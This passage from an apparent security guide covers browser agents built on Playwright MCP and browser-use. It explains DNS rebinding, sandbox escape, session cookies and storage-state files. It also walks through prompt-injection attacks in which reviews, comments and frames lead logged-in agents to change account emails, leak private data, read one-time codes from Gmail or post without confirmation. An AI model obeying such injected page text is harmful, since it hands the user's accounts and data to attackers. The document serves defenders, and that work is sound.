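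1. An attacker sets up a site at `http://rebind.example:8931`, along with the DNS server for that name. The site uses port 8931 because the port is part of the origin.
2. Ana opens the page, or her agent does. The DNS server returns the site's real address and marks the answer as valid for only a very short time.
3. A script on the page waits until the answer has expired, then sends a new request to the same name and port.
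4. The browser looks up the name again. This time the DNS server returns 127.0.0.1, the address of Ana's own machine.
5. The browser connects to the Playwright MCP server on that machine. The scheme, name and port are the same as before, so the browser treats the server as part of the attacker's site. The script can send it tool calls and read the results.

Before version 0.0.40, the server accepted these calls. GitLab's *CVE-2025-9611* (2026) says that an attacker gained access to all of the server's tools, so the page could have used them to open the shop in Ana's browser and return a snapshot of her orders. The language model plays no part in this attack, so even perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented it.

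The fix relies on the `Host` header, which browsers add to every request. It contains the name and port from the address, and a script on a page cannot change it. An application on Ana's machine sends `Host: localhost:8931`, while the attacker's page sends `Host: rebind.example:8931`, even though both requests reach the same server. According to the security company Miggo, the patched server compares the header with a list of allowed hosts and rejects anything else with a 403 Forbidden error. Developers can add names to the list with `--allowed-hosts`, but the value `*` turns the check off and brings the flaw back.

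The official description in NVD's *CVE-2025-9611 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, attributes the vulnerability to the server's failure to check a different header, `Origin`, which contains the origin of the page that made the request. In this attack both headers contain the attacker's name, so checking either one would block it. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification had required servers to check `Origin` since at least June 2025 to prevent this kind of attack. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification also prescribes the 403 response.

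Other developers missed this too. The official MCP toolkits for Ruby and Rust lacked the protection until 2026, according to Rapid7, and the Go toolkit had left it off by default. Mondoo notes that the Go flaw never affected servers using standard input and output. The same is true of Playwright MCP, whose patch concerns only the HTTP server, so most people who follow the standard installation instructions were not exposed.

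NVD rates the vulnerability's severity at 7.2 and GitLab at 8.8, using different versions of the scoring system. Both rate the potential loss of confidential data as low, which seems too mild for a browser that may be logged in to somebody's email. None of the advisories mentions an attack on real users. The demonstration in Snyk's *Exposed Dangerous Method or Function Affecting playwright package, versions <1.56.0* (2026) sends a request with a foreign `Origin` directly to the server, which proves that the check was missing but does not carry out the rebinding. Snyk credits the discovery to Jonathan Leitschuh and advises developers who use the main Playwright package to install version 1.56.0 or later.

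The patched server still has no password. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends authentication for all connections, but Playwright's list of command-line options includes no setting for it. The `Host` check stops web pages because browsers fill in that header with the hostname from the requested URL, but any other program can write `localhost` there. The risk is greatest with `--host 0.0.0.0`, which Playwright's documentation suggests for containers, because programs on other machines may then be able to call the server too. With `--shared-browser-context`, all connected clients use the same tabs and cookies.

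Since version 142, Chrome has also asked the user for permission before a public website contacts a local address. An early version that Google (2025) described in June 2025 didn't cover WebSockets, which CDP uses, but MDN's *Local network access* page now includes them. Van Ieperen considers the prompts effective against ordinary DNS rebinding but expects people to tire of them. A crawl of 45,000 websites for the same thesis found many requests to local devices, mostly from bot-detection scripts, developers' mistakes, and sites trying to reach their own apps. People who see the prompt for such harmless reasons may also click "Allow" when a malicious site triggers it.

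### From the browser to the machine

An attacker may also want the files and programs on the computer that runs the browser. Chromium protects these mainly with its sandbox, which gives the processes that handle web pages very few rights. According to Chromium's documentation, on Linux these processes give up special privileges, cannot see other processes, and can make only the system calls that a filter allows. An attacker whose page exploits a bug in the JavaScript engine therefore controls a process that can do little harm, and needs a second bug to escape the sandbox.

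With the `--no-sandbox` option, one bug may be enough to let an attacker's code run with the same rights as the browser. On a laptop, that usually means access to all of the user's own files.

Developers can disable Chromium's sandbox by accident. Playwright's ready-made container image runs browsers as root, the Linux account with full privileges, and Chromium's sandbox is not available to root. According to Playwright's *Docker* page for version 1.49, this is acceptable for people testing their own websites. For crawling other sites, the page recommends a separate user account and a settings file that lets Chromium create its sandbox. That recommendation applies to browser agents on the open web, but a developer who copies the simplest command will run the browser as root.

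Some tools can reach the machine without any browser bug. Playwright MCP's `browser_evaluate` runs code inside the page, where the sandbox and the same-origin policy apply, but `browser_run_code_unsafe` runs code in the server's Node.js process, outside the browser. Playwright's *Code Execution* page calls this "RCE-equivalent", meaning it is as powerful as remote code execution, which lets an outsider run programs of their choice on a machine. If an injected instruction on a web page leads the model to use this tool, whoever wrote the instruction can run code on Ana's computer.

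The Playwright team advises developers to enable the tool only for trusted applications, but in November 2026 Playwright's tool list put it in the core group, which is always enabled. Developers therefore have to block it in the connected application, for example by requiring the user's approval for each call. Trusting the application isn't quite enough, because even a trustworthy application can pass on a request from a model that a web page has misled.

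In browser-use 1.0, the model operates the browser by running Python code, so a developer cannot simply switch code execution off. What an injected instruction could do depends on whether that code can access files, passwords in environment variables, or the company's internal network.

A misled agent could also leak private files through ordinary browser functions. It could find a document by opening local files through `file://` addresses, then upload it to a website. Playwright MCP 0.0.55 restricted both functions by default, according to NewReleases' *microsoft/playwright-mcp v0.0.55*. The browser may open only `http:`, `https:`, `about:` and `data:` addresses, and may upload files only from the project's workspace folders. If the application has not set any, the server's current folder counts as the workspace. The option `--allow-unrestricted-file-access` removes both limits.

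Such checks are easy to get wrong. Google's Chrome DevTools MCP also confined file access to the workspace, but according to OSV's *CVE-2026-53766* (2026), it compared only the text of the path, so a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) inside the workspace could lead outside it. The flaw was present from version 0.24.0 until version 1.1.0. Playwright MCP's file limits have a simpler weakness, because code in `browser_run_code_unsafe` runs in the server process and doesn't have to use the file tools.

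The Playwright team does not present these limits as strong protection. In November 2025, Playwright's *Networking and Security* page included an instruction never to browse untrusted web content with Playwright or Playwright MCP, because "Playwright is not a secure sandbox" and web content could escape the browser and run code on the machine. Taken literally, this rules out most of what people want a browser agent to do, since even Ana's shop shows text and advertisements from strangers.

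According to the configuration page of November 2026, the file limits and lists of permitted origins are "convenience defenses" against unintended access and can be deliberately bypassed. For real isolation, the page refers developers to the permissions of the connected application. Those permissions can stop a dangerous tool call but cannot contain a page that has broken out of the browser, which requires a barrier around the whole browser.

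### What a container or virtual machine adds

A container gives a program its own view of the file system, the network and the running processes. Code that escapes from Chromium inside a container can reach the container's files but not Ana's documents, unless somebody has shared her folders with the container. By default, Docker, the most widely used container software, also lets programs make only a set list of requests to the operating system's kernel. But the container shares the host's kernel, so a serious kernel bug can let an attacker escape.

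A virtual machine has its own kernel and simulated hardware. To escape, an attacker has to defeat the software that runs the virtual machine, which has far fewer points of attack than the host kernel that containers share. A virtual machine uses more memory and starts more slowly than a container, but this is a reasonable tradeoff for an agent that visits arbitrary websites or runs model-written code.

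Either barrier works best with Chromium's own sandbox left on inside it. Agent Sandbox, a project for running agents on the container platform Kubernetes, has an example that runs Playwright and Chromium in a separate container under a non-root account. Playwright's Docker instructions include `--ipc=host` because Chrome may otherwise run out of memory, but this option can weaken the isolation by letting the container use the host's shared memory. A developer can also weaken it by repeating OpenClaw's mistake of publishing the control port on all network interfaces.

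A hosted browser moves the risk of a browser escape to the provider's machine, but Playwright MCP's server process and the Python that a browser-use model writes may still run on the developer's laptop. Both need to be isolated as much as the browser does.

No such barrier protects the accounts the agent is logged in to. If Ana's shop session is in the container, code in the container can use it, and the shop will receive an ordinary request from a customer with a valid cookie.

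## What does an agent's session contain, and how long does it last?

When Ana's agent reports that her lamp will arrive on Thursday, the browser still has the cookie that logs it in to the shop, and the agent program has a record of the run, with her name, her orders and perhaps a screenshot of her address. Browser state is what the browser keeps for the websites it visits, such as this cookie and any open tabs. Agent state is what the agent program separately keeps about its own work, such as the conversation with the model, screenshots and logs.

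The conversation and the browser's state have to be cleared separately. If Ana starts a new conversation, the model no longer receives the old pages, but Playwright MCP's browser is still logged in to the shop. If she continues the conversation with an empty browser, the browser is no longer logged in, but her orders are still in the prompt.

### What the browser keeps

| Browser state | Example at Ana's shop | How long it normally lasts |
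|---|---|---|
| Cookies | The string that identifies her login | Until a date the shop chose, or until the browser closes if it chose none |
| Local storage | Small named values, such as a colour theme or a login token | Until the shop's scripts or the user delete them |
| Session storage | A half-finished checkout in one tab | Until the tab closes |
| IndexedDB | A larger database for the shop's scripts | Until the scripts or the user delete it |
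| Cache | Copies of images and scripts | Until they go out of date or the browser needs the space |
| Open tabs | The page with her orders | Until the tab or the browser closes |
| Downloads | An invoice | Until someone deletes the file |
| Granted permissions | Access to her location or clipboard | Until someone withdraws them or the temporary session ends |

Most sites keep a login in a cookie, but some use one of the other stores. Playwright's *BrowserContext* page cites Firebase Authentication, Google's sign-in service for developers, which keeps its tokens in IndexedDB. A tool that copies only cookies would not copy such a login.

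According to Browser Use, the 0.x releases of browser-use granted clipboard access and notifications by default, so a page might have been able to read text that Ana had copied from another program. Version 1.0 saves downloads in the agent's workspace folder, which is outside the browser's profile, so deleting the profile doesn't delete her invoice.

### Browser contexts

A browser context is an isolated set of cookies and storage inside one running browser, much like an incognito window. Playwright's *Authentication* page shows a test with two contexts in the same browser, one signed in as an administrator and the other as an ordinary user. Because their cookies differ, the website treats them as two visitors, and pages in one context cannot read the other's storage. A pop-up belongs to the context of the page that opened it, so a "Sign in with Google" window completes the login in that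 same context.

A new context starts empty, and Playwright writes none of its browsing data to disk. Contexts separate only the data that websites store. Someone who controls the browser through CDP can reach every context in it, and if one agent works in two contexts, the pages from both go into that agent's history.

When Playwright MCP runs as a web server in isolated mode, each connected application gets its own context. The `--shared-browser-context` option makes them all share one. If Ana and her colleague Ben connect to the same server with this option on, and Ana's agent signs in to the shop, Ben's agent is signed in as Ana too. Ben's agent can also read the page Ana left open or navigate her tab to another page. If either agent signs out, both lose the login. They also can't use different accounts at the shop, because the context has only one set of the shop's cookies.

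Sharing a browser also keeps logins open longer. Playwright closes a headless browser after an hour without tool calls, but closes a shared one only when every client has been idle that long. If Ana and Ben share a browser, Ben's work can therefore keep Ana's login open all day.

In browser-use 1.0, an agent gets an error if it tries to run on a browser that another agent is using. Agents can still take turns, because `keep_alive=True` keeps the browser open after a run, and the next agent inherits its logins. This is convenient if both agents work for Ana, but in a web service with many customers, it could give one customer's agent access to another customer's accounts. Browser Use tells developers of such services to create a new browser for each request.

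### A login in a file

Storage state is Playwright's export of a context's cookies and local storage. After Ana signs in to the shop, the file might look like this:

```json
{
  "cookies": [
    {
      "name": "session_id",
      "value": "q7ZtR2mX9c",
      "domain": ".shop.example",
      "path": "/",
      "expires": 1798761600,
      "httpOnly": true,
      "secure": true,
      "sameSite": "Lax"
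    }
  ],
  "origins": [
    {
      "origin": "https://shop.example",
      "localStorage": [
        { "name": "theme", "value": "dark" }
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

The first part lists cookies, here just one:

- `name` and `value` are the cookie itself. The value is the string that the shop uses to find Ana's session record. A real one would be longer.
- `domain` starts with a dot, so the browser also sends the cookie to subdomains such as `pay.shop.example`.
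- `path` is `/`, which covers every page on the site.
- `expires` counts the seconds since the start of 1970. This number means midnight UTC on 1 January 2027. For a cookie without a date, Playwright writes -1. Such a cookie normally disappears when the browser closes, but the copy in the file does not.
- `httpOnly` stops scripts on the shop's pages from reading the cookie.
- `secure` limits the cookie to encrypted HTTPS connections.
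- `sameSite`, set to `Lax`, keeps the cookie out of most requests that other websites trigger.

The second part lists local storage by origin. Here it contains only a colour theme, but some sites store a login token there.

Suppose a thief copies the file to another computer, loads it into an empty context and opens the shop's address. The browser attaches the cookie, and the shop returns the page that begins "Welcome back, Ana". The thief needs neither her password nor the code from her phone, because the shop checked both before it issued the cookie. The cookie's flags don't prevent this. `httpOnly` stops scripts on a page from reading the value, but Playwright gets it from the browser and writes it out as plain text. The thief can also send the cookie from a program that ignores the flags.

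Playwright warns that someone could use the file to impersonate the account holder, and strongly discourages developers from putting it in a code repository, even a private one. It recommends keeping the file in a separate folder that Git, the usual version-control program, is set to ignore.

An export can also contain more than its owner intended, because it covers the whole context. In browser-use 0.x, a developer could export the state of their own Chrome with one command. If Ana did this to give an agent access to the shop, the file would also include the cookies for her bank and email. Chrome's cookie encryption would not protect the exported values, which are readable. A safer method is to open an empty context, sign in only to the shop and export that context's state.

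The examples on Playwright's *Profile & State* page load the saved file, `auth-state.json`, from the current folder, which is usually part of the project's workspace. Playwright MCP allows uploads from the workspace by default, so an injected instruction could lead the agent to attach the file to a form on the attacker's website. Keeping the file outside the workspace prevents this. The developer can also leave off Playwright MCP's optional storage tools, which let the model create such a file itself.

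### What the file leaves out, and when it stops working

Playwright's saved file does not include session storage, tabs, downloads, the cache, granted permissions or extensions. It includes IndexedDB only if the developer asks for it, which has been possible since version 1.51. These omissions don't matter for most sites, but if a site keeps its login in session storage, the restored browser would show the sign-in page unless the developer copied that storage with a script.

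The file has no expiry date of its own, but the login in it can end in several ways:

- The cookie reaches its expiry date and the browser discards it.
- The shop's own time limit runs out, which may happen long before the date in the cookie.
- Ana signs out, and the shop cancels her session record.
- Ana changes her password or chooses "sign out of all devices", if the shop cancels existing sessions when she does.
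- The shop notices an unfamiliar device or location and asks for the password again. A few sites go further and bind the cookie to one device.

Closing the browser and deleting the cookie are not on this list. Playwright's *Storage & Authentication* page demonstrates a "logout" in which the developer clears all cookies, reloads the page and gets the sign-in form. The form shows only that the browser no longer has the cookie. The shop received no request to cancel the session, so an earlier copy of the cookie would still work.

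Some sites also replace the cookie's value from time to time, so a file from last week may be out of date even though Ana has stayed signed in. The 0.x releases of browser-use updated the file automatically. According to Browser Use's *Authentication* page for those releases, a developer could pass a storage-state path to the browser, and the library loaded the cookies at the start, saved them periodically and at shutdown, and merged new ones into the file. If the agent signed in to a second site during a task, the library saved that login too, so a file made for one shop could gradually collect several accounts. For version 1.0.8, Browser Use instead suggests a profile directory that stays on disk between runs, or a cloud profile.

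### Five ways to start a session

The table compares the main choices. Whichever one the developer picks, the agent program keeps its own records.

| Start | What is logged in | What the browser writes to disk | What survives | Who else can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh isolated context | Nothing | Nothing with Playwright; a temporary profile with browser-use | No browser state, except downloads | Anyone who can control the browser while it runs |
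| Isolated context with storage state | The accounts in the file | Nothing new, unless the agent saves the state again | The file | Anyone with a copy of the file |
| Persistent profile | Every account the agent has signed in to and not left | The whole profile | Logins, history and settings | Later tasks with the same profile, and programs that can read it |
| The user's own Chrome | The user's everyday accounts | The user's normal profile | Everything, including tabs the agent opened | The user, and other clients the user lets connect |
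| Hosted cloud profile | Accounts the customer saved or copied there | A profile on the provider's servers | The profile, until someone deletes it | Anyone with the right access to the customer's account |

**Playwright MCP** uses a persistent profile by default. On Linux, the profile is in `~/.cache/ms-playwright-mcp/`, in a folder named after the browser and a hash (a short code) of the project's workspace path, so each project has its own logins. But if Ana signs in to the shop on Monday and on Friday, in the same project, asks the agent to summarise a forum, the agent reads the forum with a browser that can still place orders in her name. The profile is stored outside the project, so deleting the project doesn't delete it.

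Only one browser can use a profile at a time, and the server doesn't start if another browser has locked the profile. A developer who wants several sessions at once can add `--isolated`, which keeps everything in memory. An isolated headless browser loses its logins when the one-hour idle limit closes it, whereas a persistent profile keeps them for the next call. A browser with a visible window has no idle limit by default, so it stays open until someone closes it.

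**The Playwright command-line tool** has the opposite default. According to Playwright's *Sessions & Dashboard* page, it keeps cookies and storage in memory, so they last from one command to the next but disappear when the browser closes, unless the developer adds `--persistent`. A browser left open over the weekend may still be logged in on Monday. The tool's dashboard shows every running session and lets a person take over the mouse and keyboard, for instance when a site asks for a code. A developer who uses the documented option to make the dashboard listen on all networks needs to restrict who can connect.

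browser-use 1.0.8, released on 22 November 2026, starts a cloud browser by default and stops it when the run ends. `Browser('chromium')` starts a local one with a temporary profile, which the library deletes afterwards. If the developer supplies `user_data_dir`, the library keeps the profile. With the cloud browser, the library prints a live-view link to the program's error output, and Browser Use warns that anyone with the link can control the browser. Many servers save this output in log files, so anyone who can read the logs could control the browser while the session is running.

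Either tool can attach to the user's own Chrome through the debugging connection. Playwright MCP can also connect through an extension, which Playwright's *Connecting to Browsers* page recommends for getting past company sign-in systems and two-factor authentication. The agent then has logins it could not easily have obtained itself. When Playwright MCP disconnects, the browser and its pages stay open.

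browser-use has a compromise between a new profile and the user's own. `Browser('chrome', profile='Work')` copies an existing Chrome profile, starts a separate browser with it and writes nothing back. This protects the original profile from unwanted changes, but the agent still has every login in it. Browser Use points out that code the model writes can read the cookies. If the agent deletes an email, the email is gone from Ana's real account as well.

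### Profiles on somebody else's computer

A hosted profile lets an agent start already logged in on a machine where no one has entered the user's password. The providers differ in what they copy and when they save it.

Browser Use's script for copying a customer's logins to a cloud profile transfers only cookies, not local storage, IndexedDB or extensions. The profile can accumulate more data once it is in use. Browser Use's *Profile* page lists contents including local storage, site permissions and form auto-fill data, which may include a home address.

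Amazon's AgentCore service saves a profile only on request, and each save overwrites the previous one. AWS's *Using browser profiles* adds that sessions running at the same time do not receive each other's changes. Suppose two agents start from the same profile. The first signs in to the shop and saves. The second saves ten minutes later without visiting the shop, which erases the first agent's login from the profile. A customer who wants to keep both agents' changes has to run the agents in turn or give them separate profiles.

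On AgentCore, the customer's access rules determine who may manage profiles and who may load or save them. H Company offers a similar service, but there a profile belongs to the customer's whole organisation by default, and any of the organisation's agents can load it. This is convenient for a shared test account, but with Ana's personal shopping account, a colleague's agent would be able to open her orders without copying anything.

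A login can outlast a cloud browser session. An older version of Browser Use's cloud service limited sessions to 15 minutes on the free plan and 240 minutes on paid plans, but a profile could carry a login into the next session for as long as the website accepted it.

### What the agent keeps

An agent's state includes the conversation. By default, browser-use 0.x kept all earlier steps in the model's history. It also returned a record of the run, which Browser Use says included the visited addresses, screenshots, text extracted from pages, errors and the model's written reasoning. Version 1.0 no longer has a list of separate actions. According to Browser Use, developers now use the messages, any partial result and the files in the workspace.

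The model in version 1.0 also runs code in a Python session that persists between steps. If its code stores the shop's order page in a variable called `orders`, the variable is still there when the agent opens a forum. The forum's scripts cannot read the variable, but the agent can type its contents into a reply.

Some records stay on disk after the program ends. Playwright MCP's `--save-session` option writes the session to an output folder. The 0.x releases of browser-use could save the conversation, a video, a Playwright-style trace, or a HAR file, which logs the browser's network traffic. By default, the HAR file included the content of pages. HAR files can also include the cookies sent with each request, and a thief could use a file with those cookies much like a storage-state file. Developers often attach HAR files to bug reports, so they should first remove the cookies and private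 content.

Automatic redaction removes only some sensitive data. When browser-use 0.x saved a run for later replay, it replaced typed passwords with placeholders but left the page snapshots and results unchanged, and Browser Use warned that these could still contain the secrets. Redaction also covers only known values. If Ana registers her password as a secret, the software can search for that exact text, but it would not remove her address, her purchases or the last four digits of her card.

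Other companies may also hold copies. The model's provider receives the text of the pages and any screenshots, and how long it keeps them depends on its terms. Version 1.0 of the library sends screenshots for its automatic check without redacting them. The library also sends usage statistics to Browser Use unless the developer turns them off. These include the addresses visited, without the part after the question mark, and the result with emails and credentials removed. They do not include the task or the text the agent typed.

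An agent's records can stay useful to a thief longer than cookies can. After a year, the login in Ana's storage-state file will probably have stopped working, but her home address in a screenshot may still be correct.

### Ending a session

The order of the steps matters if Ana wants to end the agent's access for good:

1. She signs out on the shop's website, in the agent's browser. This normally makes the shop cancel the session record, so copies of the cookie stop working.
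2. She closes the browser, which removes anything it kept only in memory.
3. She deletes the profile or the storage-state file. The Playwright command-line tool has a `delete-data` command for this. For Playwright MCP she can delete the profile's folder, and for a hosted profile she uses the provider's settings.
4. She deletes the saved conversations, screenshots, downloads and logs that she no longer needs.

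If she deletes the profile first, she loses the cookie, but the shop's record of the session stays valid. She then has to sign in from another browser and cancel the old session there, if the shop allows it.

Signing the agent out can also sign Ana out. When the agent uses a copy of her cookies, both browsers usually send the shop the same string, so cancelling the record signs out both of them, along with every other agent that started from the same file. If Ana instead signs in separately in the agent's browser, the shop creates a second record, which she can usually cancel without signing herself out.

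## How can a web page make a logged-in agent harm its user?

An attacker who wants to misuse Ana's account doesn't need her cookie if her agent will do the work. Suppose she asks the agent what other customers think of her desk lamp, and one review contains an instruction to change the email address on her account to the reviewer's. The attack then takes four steps, which Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Web*, call injection, perception, interpretation and execution:

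1. The attacker posts the review. The shop accepts it because it is ordinary text.
2. The agent opens the lamp's page, and the snapshot includes the review along with everything else.
3. The model takes the instruction for part of Ana's task and asks for the account settings page.
4. The driver library opens that page, types the new address and clicks "Save". The browser attaches Ana's cookie to each request, so the shop makes the change.

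The attacker can now request a password reset, and the shop will send the link to the new address.

Only the third step involves a mistake. The shop published a customer's review, as it should, and the browser carried out commands from a program that Ana had started. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses one person's authority on behalf of somebody else.

The third step is the hard one for the attacker, because a model can easily recognise a blunt order to ignore previous instructions. Shapira and colleagues therefore wrote text that seemed to help with the user's task, for example by claiming that the page was out of date and that a fuller version was available elsewhere. OpenAI's Operator, an early browser agent, was less likely to raise a warning when such text recommended an action than when it commanded one.

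### Who writes the text, and what they want

The attacker can be in one of three positions, and usually wants either to trigger an action that Ana did not authorise or to get a copy of her data.

| Who wrote the text | Unauthorised action | Disclosure of data |
|---|---|---|
| The owner of a site the agent visits | A fake guide to lamps leads the agent to buy a gift card at the shop | A fake warranty form leads the agent to enter her card details |
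| Another user of a site Ana trusts | A review leads the agent to change her email address | A review leads the agent to post her home address in a public reply |
| A company with a frame on the page | An advertisement leads the agent to press a button on the page around it | An advertisement leads the agent to send her order list to the advertiser |

A site's owner controls the whole page, including text that people can't see, but first has to get the agent to visit. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) demonstrated one such attack with a hostile page containing a sign-in link for the attacker's account. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent opened the link, which logged the browser in as the attacker without any visible sign. The attacker could then read anything the user later typed into that account.

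Someone who posts on a trusted site controls only a small part of one page, but the user is already there and often logged in. Trail of Bits, a security company, sent a test user a direct message on Instagram. When the user asked the agent to summarise the page or the latest message, the agent collected contact names or pieces of other messages and passed them on. It could send them through Instagram's own chat, so the data never had to leave the site. The same attack could work on any site that shows text from other users, including Slack, LinkedIn and Wikipedia.

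The third position depends on whether the model receives the contents of frames. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven products in January and February 2026. Four read frames from other origins: ChatGPT Atlas in its agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet. On Atlas, text in a frame made the agent copy content from the surrounding page and send it to the frame's owner. A hostile page there could also take content from a frame inside it. For the other three, Roesner and Kohlbrenner had no working injection and could show only that the remaining conditions were met.

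Hostile frames inside trusted pages are the more worrying case, because advertisers' frames appear on pages where the user is logged in. A hostile page that tries to embed Ana's bank will usually get nothing, because banks tell browsers not to display their pages in other sites' frames, and browsers often withhold cookies from embedded pages. Playwright MCP's snapshots put an advertiser's text in the same outline as Ana's orders. The default settings of browser-use 0.x left such frames out, which incidentally closed this route.

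To disclose data, the agent also needs a way to send it. It can use a form, a comment box, or an ordinary web address. If the agent opens a page on the attacker's site and puts Ana's name at the end of the address, the attacker's server receives the name as part of the request. An agent that can open pages can therefore leak data even if it isn't allowed to type or click. It can also leak information that it infers. In another test by Trail of Bits, the agent searched for nearby restaurants, worked out the user's city from the results, and opened an address containing the city's name.

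A page can cause harm later, without giving the model any instructions, if the agent remembers false information from it. Several of the products that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested remembered facts from earlier pages and used them in answers about other sites. The researchers suggest that a false phone number for Ana's bank could enter this memory from a phishing page, and the agent might give it to her weeks later.

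### Why the web's own defences allow it

Browsers and websites have strong protections against hostile pages, but most of them work by distinguishing the user and the site's own pages from everyone else. Because the agent acts as the user, these protections may not block harmful actions that a hostile page gets it to take.

The **same-origin policy** restricts scripts but does not restrict an agent that reads and types as a person does. The review that led the agent to change Ana's email address ran no script, and everything happened on the shop's own origin, so the policy did not apply. If the attacker wants data from a second site, the agent opens that site as a logged-in customer.

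A **content security policy** is a list that a website sends with its pages to tell the browser which scripts it may run and where they may come from. It protects against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker inserts a script into a page, for instance through a review that the site hasn't properly filtered. With a good policy, the browser refuses to run that script. The policy doesn't block a prompt injection, because the injection is plain language and the agent that acts on it is outside the page. Shapira and colleagues point out that filters that remove scripts from customers' reviews also fail, because the text contains no code to remove. A policy can also limit where a page's scripts and forms send data, but it does not stop the agent from opening a new address.

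**Anti-forgery tokens** protect against a different trick. Without them, a hostile page could contain a hidden copy of the shop's settings form and submit it from Ana's browser, which might attach her cookie. This is cross-site request forgery. To prevent it, the shop puts a random value in its real form:

```html
<form action="/account/email" method="post">
  <input type="hidden" name="token" value="h4Vx81pQ">
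  <input type="email" name="new_email">
  <button type="submit">Save</button>
</form>
```

The shop rejects any request that doesn't include the token it gave to Ana's session. The hostile page can copy the form but can't get the token, because the same-origin policy stops it from reading the shop's pages. But the agent loads the real form, fills in the box and presses the real button, so the browser submits the token without the model needing to see it.

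The newer protections against request forgery fail in the same way. The agent's request comes from the shop's own page, so the browser includes cookies marked `SameSite`, and the `Origin` header contains the shop's name. Trail of Bits compares the result to request forgery because the instruction comes from an outsider and the browser supplies the user's cookies automatically.

Some sites ask for a password or a one-time code before an important change, which interrupts the attack unless the agent can get the code.

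### How a comment led to an account takeover

Perplexity Comet could get the code in the summer of 2025. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, demonstrated an attack that began with a comment on Reddit and ended with control of the user's Perplexity account. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. Their demonstration went like this:

1. The user opens a Reddit discussion and clicks Comet's button for summarising the page. One of the comments is behind a spoiler tag, which hides its text from readers until they click on it.
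2. Comet sends the page's text to its model, including the hidden comment.
3. Following the comment, the agent opens the user's Perplexity account page and reads the email address there.
4. It goes to Perplexity's login page under a slightly different host name, with a dot at the end. The browser treats this as a separate site, where the user is not yet logged in. The agent enters the email address, and Perplexity sends a one-time code.
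5. The agent opens Gmail, where the user is logged in, and reads the code.
6. It replies to the Reddit comment with the address and the code, which the attacker can use to log in.

The user clicked once, to ask for a summary. The agent then moved between three sites, all of which received only valid requests. The login code was supposed to prove that the person logging in could read the user's email, but this check was useless because the agent could read that email too.

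Chaikin and Sahib say the attack worked because Comet passed the page to the model without separating the user's request from the page's text. The comment used no technical flaw in Reddit or Gmail. The damage was as large as it was because the browser was logged in to the user's accounts. If it had not been signed in to Gmail, the same comment would have failed at the fifth step.

Brave reported the problem on 25 July 2025. Perplexity released a first fix two days later, but a retest found it incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that the attack no longer worked, and Brave published the details on 20 August. Further testing then showed that Perplexity still had not fully dealt with this kind of attack. Brave later reported similar problems in other browsers, according to Sahib's *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, and OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released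 ChatGPT Atlas.

### What the browser puts within reach

The harm from an injection depends on which browser the agent uses. In 2025, Shapira and colleagues compared four agents on a travel website they built for the test, where visitors could leave comments. They posted hostile comments and images as an ordinary visitor would, then gave each agent a harmless task such as summarising the page.

| Kind of browser | Agent tested | Accounts within reach | The user's files |
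|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own, through an extension | Do Browser | Every account the user has open | If the user gave permission |
| A clean browser on the user's computer | Browser Use | Those the agent signs in to during the task | Yes |
| A remote browser that keeps nothing | OpenOperator | None from the user's own browser | No |
| A remote browser that can keep logins | OpenAI Operator | Those the user has signed in to there | No |

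The attacker gained the most from the extension, Do Browser. One comment led it to join a video call with the user's camera and microphone on, which was possible because the user had earlier allowed Google Meet to use them. Another led it to post a tweet in the user's name confessing to stealing money. The extension also gave away a saved Facebook password.

The clean browser had no logins at the start, so an attacker could not have posted as the user in this way unless the agent had signed in during its task. However, the clean browser did not protect the files on the user's computer. A comment led Browser Use to open the `hosts` file, a system file that lists network names, and submit its contents to the attacker's server. That file was harmless, but the same method would have worked on a more private document.

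Remote browsers had no access to the user's files or everyday logins, but an attacker could still disrupt the task. An instruction in an image made OpenOperator reload a page until it crashed. In one test, OpenAI Operator left the test site for a news site, and in another it described New York instead of summarizing the page as the user had asked. Operator usually asked for confirmation before posting anything. But when the user said they were going for coffee and wanted the job done from start to finish, it posted a silly comment under the user's name without asking. This scenario is realistic because people hand tasks to agents so that they can do something else.

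Shapira and colleagues then ran browser-use with several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and repeated each attack 20 times per model. Attacks meant to stop the task or send the agent to another site succeeded in 90–100% of trials, and attacks meant to steal files or post on social media succeeded in 80–100%. These rates are high partly because the researchers slightly reworded some of the harder attacks until they worked on a given model. Both models are now very old, and the library has since been rebuilt, so the rates are weak evidence of how vulnerable browser-use is today.

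The comparison between browsers is less dated, because it depends on where the cookies and files are. `Browser('chrome')` belongs in the first row. The default cloud browser of browser-use 1.0.8 belongs in one of the last two, although the model's Python code may still reach the developer's files. Playwright MCP's persistent profile starts clean, but after a few months of logins it may be nearly as valuable to an attacker as the user's own profile.

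### How often does private data reach the next site?

Mind the Web mostly tested whether particular attacks could work. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues used their own benchmark, SOPBench, to measure how often data crosses from one site to another. In each run, the user first asks the agent to do something on a *source* page that involves private information, such as checking an order. The user then asks for a harmless task on a *sink* page from a different origin, such as replying to a comment. The attacker has put a request for the private information on the sink page, and the run counts as a violation if the agent writes exactly that information into the page.

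The source pages come from ten categories: online shops, banks, airlines, email, calendars, messages, personnel systems, document stores, health insurers and pharmacies. The sink pages imitate X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms, which makes 50 combinations of source and sink. Nearly all the pages are synthetic, so no real person's data was at risk.

Wang and colleagues used two methods to write the hostile text. In the first, they wrote it by hand to suit each site, so that on GitHub it looked like guidance for dealing with a bug report. In the second, one language model kept rewriting the text while another scored how well each version worked on the agent. The rates for the 50 combinations ranged roughly as follows:

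| Browser | Runs per combination | Text written by hand | Text improved by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 100 | 17–100% | 55–100% |
| SeeAct | 100 | 22–100% | 73–100% |
| BrowserOS | 100 | Under 10% to 100% | 31–100% |
| Perplexity Comet | 3 | 0 of 3 to 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 3 | 0 of 3 to 3 of 3 | Not tested |

VisualWebArena and SeeAct are older research agents, while the other three are complete browsers. Each open-source agent ran with GPT-5.4-mini, o3 and GPT-5.4, and the ranges cover all three models.

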